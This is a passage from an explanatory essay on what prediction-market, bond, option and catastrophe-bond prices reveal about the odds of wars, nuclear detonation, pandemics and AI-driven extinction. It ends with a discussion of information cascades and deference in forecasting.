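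These corrected figures are rough because they leave out a second term in Le's formula, and many of the political contracts were about elections, not weapons. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents, where readers would most like help. Le started from raw prices, so the slope already includes any effect of the settlement discount, and subtracting the discount as well would correct for it twice.

### Whether it happens and when

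People increasingly use market prices as warnings. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using the odds as early indicators of threats. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) tests how much warning these prices give, using every trade on Polymarket up to September 2026.

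The main example is the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. One week earlier, a contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, one for a strike by 31 March cost 63 cents, and one for a strike by the end of December cost 75 cents. Someone who saw only the first price would have thought a strike unlikely, but all three together showed that traders expected a strike and didn't know when it would come. If there was going to be a strike in 2026, traders gave about a 27% chance (20/75) of it coming within the week.

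Traders had earlier made the opposite mistake, expecting a strike too soon. In mid-January, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but no strike came by then. The contract for 28 February cost about 60 cents on 30 January and had fallen to 7 cents by the day before the strike.

Fan and colleagues then collected 208 unscheduled events that did happen, such as strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings, and found the first public report of each. One day before that report, 193 of the events had a contract trading, and the price was 50 cents or higher for 109 of them (56%). A week before the report, the share was 43% of the events that had a contract trading at that point. For comparison, the researchers looked at 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks. One day ahead, prices pointed to the correct outcome for all 51.

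Military events were the least expected. The median price a day before the event was 97 cents for talks and meetings but only 32 cents for strikes. This makes sense because governments usually announce meetings and try to hide attacks.

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before the outcome, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve to "No", so a person who always said "No" would be 74% accurate without ever giving a warning. In 1,000 such markets, prices could be right about all 740 events that don't happen, wrong about 96 of the 260 that do (more than a third), and still be 90.4% accurate.

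Fan and colleagues therefore recommend that exchanges also publish recall, which measures what share of the events that happened were priced at 50 cents or more beforehand. Well-calibrated prices can still have low recall, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Even a perfectly calibrated market might price nuclear war at 2 or 3 cents the day before it began.

Short-term warnings are more often right when they are based on all the deadlines together. Fan and colleagues treated any probability of at least 50% as a warning that an event would happen within seven days. When they used a single contract, 24% of the warnings were right, and they caught 44% of the events. When they calculated the probability from all the deadlines, 45% of the warnings were right, but they caught 19% of the events.

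We can read the nuclear contracts the same way. The last trades listed in Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31* were at about 5 cents, and those in Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by June 30* were at 11 or 12 cents. So traders were paying about 5 cents for the rest of March and 7 cents for the following three months. A 5% risk every four weeks would come to almost 50% over a year. Traders may have thought the war made March unusually dangerous, or they may have overpaid for a cheap bet on a frightening event.

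### Thin trading and disputed outcomes

The nuclear market drew about $850,000, but much less of that was in the year-end contract, which produced the 22% figure. Struct counted 365 traders and a total of $139,000 in that contract, compared with 1,014 traders in the March contract and 626 in the June one. The analyst Dustin Gouker warned at the time, in a comment quoted by The Daily Dot, that a thinly traded market can send false signals. The price of the June contract was unstable. One user posted a screenshot of it at 17% on the Tuesday of the controversy, about one and a half times its price in the last trades.

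Pushing a low price down also takes much more money than pushing it up. Of the last 25 entries that Struct lists for the March contract, 23 are for less than $20. The other two are the two sides of one trade, in which one person paid $135 for 2,750 "Yes" shares and another paid about $2,620 for the matching "No" shares. The person betting against a detonation had to put up 19 times as much, to win at most $135. A few enthusiasts with small sums can therefore hold up the price of an unlikely event unless someone with much more money finds it worthwhile to bet against them.

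Heavier trading does not fully correct errors in market prices. Fan and colleagues found no sign that more heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning of events. In Le's data, the prices of large trades in Kalshi's political markets were further from the eventual frequencies than the prices of small trades, although this result did not replicate on Polymarket. Fan and colleagues also classified 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as fake volume from wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without really changing their positions.

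A price also depends on how traders expect the exchange to interpret its rules. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, and if somebody disputes it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl by dancing on stage. Polymarket decided she had, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. Weeks later, traders were angry with both exchanges over contracts on Iran. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how hard it is to write rules that fit untidy real events.

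The nuclear contract was to be resolved by "a preponderance of credible reporting". That standard would have been enough to settle whether a city had been attacked. But if foreign scientists had believed they had detected a small underground test and the government had denied carrying it out, traders would have been betting partly on what the press and the token holders would conclude.

### Traders who know too much

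In the crisis over Iran, some people seem to have had information that market prices did not reflect. A *New York Times* analysis cited by Truthout found that, on the day before the strike, traders bet a total of $855,000 on an attack within the next day, in more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 each. At least 16 accounts that bet that day made more than $100,000 each. Fan and colleagues mention reports that six new accounts earned about $1.2 million in total from bets placed in the final hours.

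In another case, prosecutors have charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces sergeant. They allege that he knew in advance about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and made more than $400,000. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 7 December 2026, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. Futurism reports that Israel has also arrested civilians and army reservists for using classified information to bet on air strikes.

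Defenders of prediction markets argue that informed trading benefits everyone else. Someone who knows that an attack is coming and buys "Yes" pushes the price up, which lets people without secret information see that the risk has risen. If only people without special knowledge could trade, the price would add little to what newspapers already report. The desire for profit also leads outsiders to do research and correct mistakes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a study in which a small group of consistently skilled Polymarket traders seemed to make later prices more accurate. Polymarket argued in March that people affected by the attacks on Iran had dozens of questions, and that its markets could answer them in ways television news could not.

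The evidence from Iran gives this defence only limited support. The contract for 28 February stood at 7 cents a day before the strike, so the price did not yet reflect whatever insiders knew. Fan and colleagues tested whether purchases by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a good record on timing helped to predict an event within three days. None did once they took the current price into account. They found that a few accounts were skilled at betting on dates, but their owners mostly made money without giving the public an earlier warning. Such profits do not prove secret knowledge, because some traders will get the date right through luck or skill.

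If insiders did move prices early enough to warn civilians of an attack, they would also warn the country about to be attacked. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, argues that this is already happening, and Project On Government Oversight's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026) warns that the chance of profit encourages people to trade on military information. In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo forbidding troops and civilian staff to trade on non-public information, whether or not it is classified (Tupikova, 2026, *Hegseth Bans Pentagon Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*). If such bans work, prices will reflect less of what officials know.

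### Whether payouts encourage harm

Critics also fear that a person who can profit from a disaster might help cause it. Senator Chris Murphy told *The New York Times* it was likely that some of the people who decided on war with Iran had bet on it. This was a suspicion, and nobody has shown that a bet influenced the decision.

The fear that people will influence events to win bets is more realistic for some events than others. Only $139,000 had been traded on the year-end nuclear contract, so the possible winnings were trivial next to the consequences of using a nuclear weapon. But traders had bet more than $529 million on whether and when the United States would attack Iran, and an official might be able to delay a strike by a day, or leak a plan, without changing the course of a war. Contracts on one person's fate are more worrying still, because a single individual could decide the outcome.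 In April 2026 Polymarket removed a market on American pilots shot down over Iran and said it should never have posted it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

Manipulation of this kind would make the price a better forecast, because the trader could bring about the predicted outcome, but the market would also make the world more dangerous.

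### The law on war contracts

The United States is tightening its rules on prediction markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, can already block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reproduces the statute. In June 2026 the commission proposed a framework for using this power and called such contracts highly likely to be against the public interest, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. It approved the final version on 4 December, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

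Many senators want a ban that does not depend on the CFTC's judgement. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). It would ban regulated exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or an individual's death. The bill will go to the president if the House of Representatives also passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise it will lapse. Its main sponsor, Adam Schiff, also wants Congress to overturn the CFTC's new rule, which he considers too friendly to the industry (Hindustan Times, *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*).

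Neither measure clearly covers a contract like the nuclear one. The Senate bill applies to contracts that expressly refer to war or the other listed subjects (Project Euthyna, *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers*, 2026). The nuclear contract's rules mentioned "offensive usages" but not war, and a test could have triggered the payout. Regulators and courts might still decide that such a contract is covered.

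The larger gap is that Polymarket runs its international exchange offshore, outside the American ban. A 2022 settlement requires it to keep Americans off that exchange, and the CFTC is investigating whether it has done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets*. Even if the new rules work as intended, people will probably still see prices for war on exchanges that American regulators do not supervise.

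### How to read a low price

A reader who comes across a low price for a catastrophe can get more out of it by taking these steps in order:

1. Read the rules and list everything that would make the contract pay. If the list includes events other than the one you care about, estimate what share of the probability belongs to yours.
2. Look at the other deadlines for the same question. They show whether traders think the event is unlikely altogether or only unlikely to happen soon.
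3. Work out what a buyer of "No" would earn per year if nothing happened. If this is no more than a safe investment pays, the price shows only that traders think the chance is small, and it can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%.
4. Check how many people traded that particular contract, how recently, and whether other platforms have a similar figure for the same event.
5. Correct the price using the record of similar contracts, if there is one. Don't subtract the settlement discount as well if the record already includes it.

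A contract on an event in the coming year that trades at 3 cents fails the third test. A buyer of "No" would earn only about 3.1%, which gives traders no reason to push the price lower, so the true chance could be close to zero. No procedure can turn the price of a contract on human extinction into a reliable estimate, because people who bet on extinction could never collect their winnings.

The 22% price passes the third test easily, because a buyer of "No" stood to earn about 34% a year. It does badly on the fourth, because the market had only 365 traders. Adjusting the price with Le's slopes for political contracts gives a probability of between 10% and 14% for a detonation of any kind. If deliberate attacks accounted for a quarter of that probability, roughly as the Manifold price suggested, the chance of an attack by the end of the year was about 3%. That is close to David Gross's estimate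 of 2% a year for nuclear war, although the two estimates are not independent if traders and physicists were reading the same news.

The weakest part of this calculation is the share for attacks, which is based on a small play-money market. If the true share were a tenth, the answer would be about 1%, and if it were a half, the answer would be as much as 7%.

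## Whether stock, bond and interest-rate prices register catastrophe

Only a few hundred people traded Polymarket's year-end nuclear contract, whereas investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of US government bonds every day, and many of them earn their living by spotting dangers before others do. Some economists therefore look to financial markets for a better estimate of catastrophic risk. They reason that if well-informed investors thought civilisation might soon end, they would presumably trade on that belief and move prices, so calm markets are evidence against an imminent catastrophe.

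### From extinction risk to interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument to AI, using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. This rate depends partly on how much people want to save. People save less if they expect to die before they can spend the money, or to be so much richer that they will hardly need it. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. Real rates should therefore rise if people expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich.

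To work out the size of the effect, suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Let c₀ be their consumption this year and c₁ their consumption next year, and let u′(c) be the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes c. If δ is the chance of human extinction during the year, and β is a number just below 1 that represents impatience, the two choices are equally good when

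u′(c₀) = β(1 − δ)(1 + r)u′(c₁).

Economists often assume that u′(c) = c^−σ, where a larger σ means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. If consumption grows at a rate g, then c₁ = (1 + g)c₀, and for small percentages the equation becomes

r ≈ ρ + δ + σg,

where ρ is impatience expressed as an annual rate. In their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists include extinction risk in ρ, but the formula is easier to read with the two apart.

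If impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2% and σ is 1, the real rate should be 3%. An annual extinction risk of 1% (26% over thirty years) would raise it to about 4%. Lenders would want roughly an extra dollar a year for every hundred lent, to compensate for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money. If people were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate should be 31%.

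Actual rates were far lower. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

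The evidence is better for the argument's claim about growth than for its claim about extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. For extinction, Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence and relied on studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People evidently invest less in their future when they expect to die early, but this doesn't show that bond prices would respond to a danger everyone shares.

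Even if the formula is right, it can only help rule out very high estimates. Experts in the XPT gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, or about 0.08% a year, and superforecasters gave 1%, or about 0.013% a year. If every investor switched from one estimate to the other, real rates should change by less than 0.07 percentage points, and long-term rates often move that much in a day. Michael Dickens's 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 comes to about 0.9% a year, which would be easier to detect. But the formula gave a rate of 3% without any extinction risk, while the actual 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022, an error more than twice as large as the effect Dickens's estimate would have.

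### When people expect to survive

The formula also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. If people expect to survive a disaster but be much poorer afterwards, they have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. The table shows how the rate should change when σ is 2.

| What savers expect each year | Change in the real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction | +1.0 |
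| Growth one percentage point faster | +2.0 |
| 1% chance that everyone's consumption halves | −2.9 |
| 1% chance of extinction and 0.33% chance that consumption halves | 0 |

In the last row, savers face a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years, but the interest rate is the same as if they faced none. This matters most for nuclear war, which could have either outcome. A calm bond market could mean that investors see no risk of nuclear war, or that they see two kinds of risk whose effects on interest rates cancel out.

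The effect of growth on interest rates is uncertain too. Doubt about how fast the economy will grow also makes people save more, and the benefits of AI might go mostly to some households. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives control the largest share of its labour, and expecting this raises interest rates substantially today. A second model by the same economist has the opposite result: AI could raise growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Economists would have to settle which model is closer to the truth before anyone could infer expectations about AI from bond prices.

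### The trader who never gets paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that bond traders who are right about extinction never get paid, any more than people who bet on it in a prediction market. Suppose a trader becomes certain that AI will kill everyone in 2030. The trader could bet that interest rates will rise, but would make money only if other investors came to share the fear while there was still time to enjoy the profit. If the trader is wrong, the bet loses money and the trader may lose their job. So at most, interest rates today reflect what traders think other investors will believe in a few years.

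Critics of the interest-rate argument add that selling the bet early does not solve the problem. Nobody should want to own a bet on extinction on the last day, so nobody should buy it the day before in the hope of selling it, and so on back to the present.

People who expect the world to end could still affect interest rates by saving less and spending more. But the world's savings are so large that even a few billionaires spending heavily would make no visible difference. Tens of millions of people would have to change their habits, and interest rates would then reflect the opinions of ordinary savers more than the judgement of the best-informed traders, which is the main reason for trusting markets. People who expect the world to end could also borrow heavily and never repay, but few banks offer large unsecured loans for thirty years, so a long mortgage is about the closest most people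 can get.

The objection is weaker when a danger becomes obvious well in advance. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in five years, everyone could agree about it beforehand, and the first traders to act might profit. AI might also speed up growth, or cause a series of frightening accidents, for years before it threatened everyone. But Yudkowsky doubts that people would agree about AI in time. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against a slow, visible approach to extinction, but hardly any against a sudden one.

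### Why a second asset does not help

Investors often work out a probability by comparing two prices. For example, they estimate expected inflation from the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show why this fails for extinction. Suppose asset A pays an uncertain amount A on some future date and asset B pays B on the same date. Let M be the value today of a dollar on that date, which depends on how rich or poor people are by then. If q is the chance of extinction before that date, the ratio of the two prices is

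(1 − q)E[M × A | survival] / (1 − q)E[M × B | survival],

where E means the average over everything that might happen if people survive. After extinction no payment is worth anything to anyone, so both assets lose all their value, and the factor (1 − q) cancels. If two assets cost $60 and $30 when q is zero, they should cost $48 and $24 when q is 20%. The first still costs twice as much as the second.

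A reader therefore can't work out the chance of extinction by comparing the prices of shares and bonds, or gold and land, if they pay off at the same time. Extinction risk affects only the value of later payments compared with money today, which is the interest rate, and many other things influence that too. But if the ratio between the prices of two such assets changes, something other than the chance of extinction must have changed.

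### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi also studied how bond prices move when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, so the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

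The researchers then sorted the releases by how a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed. The forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group but changed little around the second.

To check whether this could be luck, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, random dates produced changes as large as those around all 30 actual dates about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, and about 13% of the time in a window of 30 days. For the 17 "faster" releases, the figures were 0.7% and 4%. The pattern probably isn't luck, but it rests on only 30 dates, many of them close together.

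On the simplest theory, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely. If the whole change came from extreme outcomes, each release would have lowered the annual probability investors assigned to them by about 0.1 percentage points, and all 30 releases together by 2.9 points. Unless other news raised the probability again between releases, investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, or 59% over thirty years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought extreme outcomes were that likely, and Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large.

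Other economists have suggested explanations that don't involve catastrophe. In Maresca's second model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and want to save more. Ricardo Caballero proposes that the gains from AI go mainly to rich households, who save much of them, which lowers interest rates. Howard Kung and colleagues think that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. That fits the data less well, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Companies might also borrow more to invest in AI, but that should raise interest rates.

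*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed-model release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-model release. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. If investors had been reacting to AI progress in general, yields should have moved the same way for both types.

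The two studies suggest that news about AI affects bond prices, but they give no reason to change an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the simplest theory were right and fear of extinction caused the whole effect, the results would mean that each impressive new model made investors less afraid.

### Cowen's challenge

In August 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to bet on their fears with put options (*Mistakes in financial economics*, Marginal Revolution). A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. If a share index stands at $100, a one-year option to sell it at $50 might cost 40 cents. The option will probably expire worthless, but if the index falls to $30, the owner can buy at $30 and sell at $50, gaining $20, or fifty times the option's cost.

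Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and keeping the rest of one's savings invested as usual. Cowen thinks many and perhaps almost all of the bad scenarios include periods of great alarm, when the options would pay off before everyone died. Few people who worry about catastrophe buy them, and Cowen suspects that, deep down, they don't expect things to get that bad. Strange Loop Canon also asks why people who expect disaster don't buy long-dated put options and keep renewing them.

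Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that betting against the market made no sense given his views. Chivers's median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, so the bet would lose. He also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gives a similar answer. People worried about AI safety believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this could lead to extinction. For an investor, the first belief matters more, and it is a reason to buy shares. The opposite view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias reports that the advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and would have paid off well.

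Rough numbers show what the two sides disagree about. An option that pays fifty times its cost breaks even if the chance of a payout is 2% a year. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and thinks half of such catastrophes would start with a crash in which they could still collect. Their chance of a payout is then about 1% a year, so on average they would get back only half of what they spent. They might buy the options anyway, as people buy house insurance, but not buying them is no sign of insincerity. If they thought nearly every catastrophe would start with such a crash, the options would be roughly a fair bet.

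So the challenge mainly tests what people expect to happen before the disaster. It is hardest to answer for people who predict years of visible chaos first, but even their options would pay off only if share prices fell during that chaos. If AI companies' profits kept soaring while the danger grew, the options would expire worthless year after year.

### What investors saw in 1914, 1962 and 2020

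Past disasters and near-disasters let us check how much warning prices gave investors. The historian Ferguson (2008) argues in *Earning from History?* that the First World War took investors by surprise. According to Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, political events moved prices in the London bond market, then the world's biggest financial market, much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. An article on History News Network reports Ferguson's finding that the financial press did not consider the possibility of war until 22 July 1914, more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and only days before the first declaration of war.

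In early August so many investors tried to sell that stock exchanges around the world closed, and London's stayed shut until the end of the year. During those months, any market estimate had to come from unofficial trading. Austrian government bonds fell by 23% in that trading between 8 July and 19 December, French ones by 15%, British ones by 9.6% and Russian ones by 8.8%, according to Ferguson's figures in *Global Player*.

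These falls also show why stable prices are hard to interpret. If investors in early July had seen a 10% chance of such a war, Austrian bonds should have lost only about 2.3% of their value and British bonds about 1%. Stable prices that month therefore don't prove that investors thought war was impossible. The rush to sell in August is better evidence that the war surprised them. Either way, bond prices in early July gave little reason to expect a world war.

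During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, share prices fell much less than the danger seemed to warrant. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found a clear break in American prices on 23 October, the day after President Kennedy's televised address, but prices had fallen more on some earlier days that year. They quote a journalist who put the total fall at about 7%, most of which investors had recovered by the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. Looking only at the worst 1% of daily returns, they found that rising uncertainty had lowered share prices significantly in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

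A 7% fall is compatible with very different beliefs. If investors thought a nuclear war would halve the value of American shares, the fall implies a 14% chance of war. If they thought shares would lose only a fifth of their value, it implies 35%, near the lower end of Kennedy's own estimate, which his adviser Theodore Sorensen reported as between one in three and even. If they thought a war would kill everyone, they had no reason to sell. Burdekin and Siklos doubt that share prices can properly reflect something as final as nuclear annihilation. They also point out that in 1940, when France and Poland faced extinction as independent countries, their main share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks.

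The stock market as a whole barely moved during the 1962 missile crisis, but differences between companies are more informative. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that companies headquartered in cities more likely to be hit by Soviet missiles did worse. This suggests that investors took the threat seriously. The comparison works because investors expected some companies to survive a war and others not to, so the danger affected the companies' relative prices, whereas a risk of extinction would not.

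In early 2020 the overall market again gave little warning. China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January, but the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February. The superforecasters made their 3% forecast for COVID-19 cases the next day, so a reader who checked both sources would have been falsely reassured by each. By 23 March the index had fallen by 34%. As in 1962, the differences between companies were more informative. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that shares in American companies with more exposure to China were already doing worse than others before the general crash.

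The pandemic supports Cowen on one point, because people who bought put options in time made a lot of money and were still able to spend it. Yudkowsky mentions an acquaintance, Wei Dai, who reported doing so. But the pandemic also shows how risky it is to infer extinction risk from interest rates. In about two weeks in March, the real yield on ten-year US bonds rose by roughly a percentage point as many investors sold whatever they could to raise cash. By the formula, the same rise could mean investors had come to fear a 1% annual chance of extinction.

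### Catastrophe bonds and deep put options

Some prices give usable estimates for disasters that leave investors alive and courts working. Insurers issue catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of events such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Buyers put their money into a secure account and earn interest plus a premium. If the specified event happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise, the buyers get it back after a few years. Buyers have good reason to study the risk because they expect to be alive to collect their money.

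Suppose such a bond pays 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and buyers lose everything they put in if the event happens. They would break even if the chance of the event were about 6% a year. Buyers usually want to do much better than break even in return for the risk, so the true chance might be only 2% or 3%, and the premium is best read as an upper limit on that chance.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds that covered pandemics. The riskier class covered coronaviruses and several other kinds of virus, and paid 11.1 percentage points above a standard interest rate. In April 2020 COVID-19 triggered a payout, and investors in that class lost all their principal. The payout came weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, because the terms required twelve weeks to pass and cases in poorer countries to be growing fast enough. As with prediction-market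 contracts, the premium reflected the chance of meeting the terms, which is not quite the chance of a pandemic. There is no similar price for nuclear war, which insurers normally exclude.

Put options pay whenever share prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A reader can estimate the chance of a large fall by comparing the prices of two options. Suppose the one-year option to sell the index at 50 costs 40 cents, as before, and an option to sell at 45 costs 32 cents. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 8 cents, and receives $5 if the index ends the year below 45 and nothing if it ends above 50. If we ignore interest, this price implies a chance of about 0.08/5, or 1.6%, that the index will roughly halve.

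This estimate is also likely to be too high, because people will pay extra for money that arrives when they most need it. If a dollar is worth four times as much to investors after such a crash as it is now, the real chance is about 0.4%. That chance includes ordinary financial crises as well as wars and pandemics. American share prices fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009 because of bad mortgages and failing banks, so most of the 0.4% probably doesn't come from the catastrophes that worry Cowen's opponents.

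## What is lost when many people defer, and how to combine estimates

Deference can be sensible for each person and still leave the group with a worse forecast. For example, an investor who studies hurricane records before buying a catastrophe bond helps to set a price that anyone can look up for free. Someone who only wants to know the risk does well to read the price and skip the research. But if every investor did that, the price would no longer reflect any research.

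### If nobody pays to find out

In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz turned this into a paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If a price reflected everything that anyone had learned, traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who just looked at the price, so they would stop paying. But a market where nobody did research couldn't last either, because the price would contain no information and a trader could profit by paying for some.

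Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices can reveal only part of what traders know. In their model, the return on an asset has one part that traders can learn at a cost c and another that nobody can learn. Informed traders buy when they expect a high return, which pushes up the price. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so other people can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Traders keep paying for research until the advantage only just covers the cost. At that point,

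(variance of the return for someone who knows only the price) / (variance for someone who paid) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, people who rely on the price face 22% more variance than people who did the research. The dearer the research, the less the price reveals.

In this model, the price stays equally informative when supply varies more at random, because the extra variation gives informed traders more chances to profit and draws in enough of them to offset it. By the same logic, people who bet on a nuclear detonation for the thrill help pay for other people's research, but only if they bet enough to make the research worthwhile.

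The paradox applies less strictly to forecasting sites, where people work for points or out of interest, but these volunteers may also do little research. In *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, Paal describes a tournament in which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment asked 1,375 people to forecast the answers to security questions, on average 521 days ahead. Participants spent about 1.3 minutes on each question, and the most accurate group spent about 1.8. Paal is unsure whether these times include research done elsewhere.

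Participants make a combined forecast worse when they copy it and submit it as their own, though readers who adopt it privately do no harm. Suppose 20 people on a site study a risk and settle on 0.5%, and 80 others copy them. The 20 then find new evidence and raise their estimates to 5%. Until the copiers update their estimates, the median stays at 0.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds rises only to the equivalent of a 0.8% probability. Visitors to the site see what looks like the considered view of 100 people, when only 20 studied the risk.

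### How a herd settles on the wrong answer

Copying can do more damage when people answer one after another. *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes a classroom version of an experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt. An urn is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. One at a time, students draw a marble, look at it in secret, put it back and announce whether they think the urn is mostly red or mostly blue. A single draw matches the urn's majority colour two times in three.

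The first student announces the colour of the marble they drew. Suppose the second also announces the colour they drew, even when the two draws conflict and the evidence is evenly balanced. If both say red, the third student knows of two red draws. If the third then draws blue, the evidence still favours red by 2 to 1, so the sensible answer is red. But the class learns nothing from this answer, because the third student would have said red whatever the draw. The fourth student is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after. Economists call this an information cascade.

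If we consider the students in pairs, both draws are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases, the draws conflict and cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. A herd is therefore four times as likely to form around the right answer as around the wrong one, so it forms around the wrong answer one time in five.

Adding students doesn't improve these odds. The herd forms after 3.6 announcements on average, so a class of a thousand usually knows no more than its first few members did. If 101 students had written down their draws privately, the majority draw would have pointed to the wrong answer less than one time in a thousand.

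Joining the herd is reasonable for each student, because someone who joins is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who relies on their own draw. An outsider who treated a thousand matching answers as a thousand separate pieces of evidence would be almost certain of the answer, though the evidence supports only 80% confidence.

People herd less reliably in the laboratory than the theory predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, found cascades in most rounds where the early answers made following rational. But when Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, examined people's reasons, the rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices better than correct updating did. People who follow their own signal after a herd has formed are less accurate themselves, but their answers give everyone after them new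 evidence.

Forecasters who state probabilities are less exposed to this problem than students who can only name a colour. If each student had announced the probability that the urn was mostly red, every red draw would have doubled the odds and every blue draw would have halved them, so the class could have worked out each draw. The problem returns if forecasters just repeat the latest figure, or if people can see only what others do. Someone who sees no neighbours preparing for a pandemic can't tell whether they all considered the risk or copied each other.

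### Seeing other people's estimates

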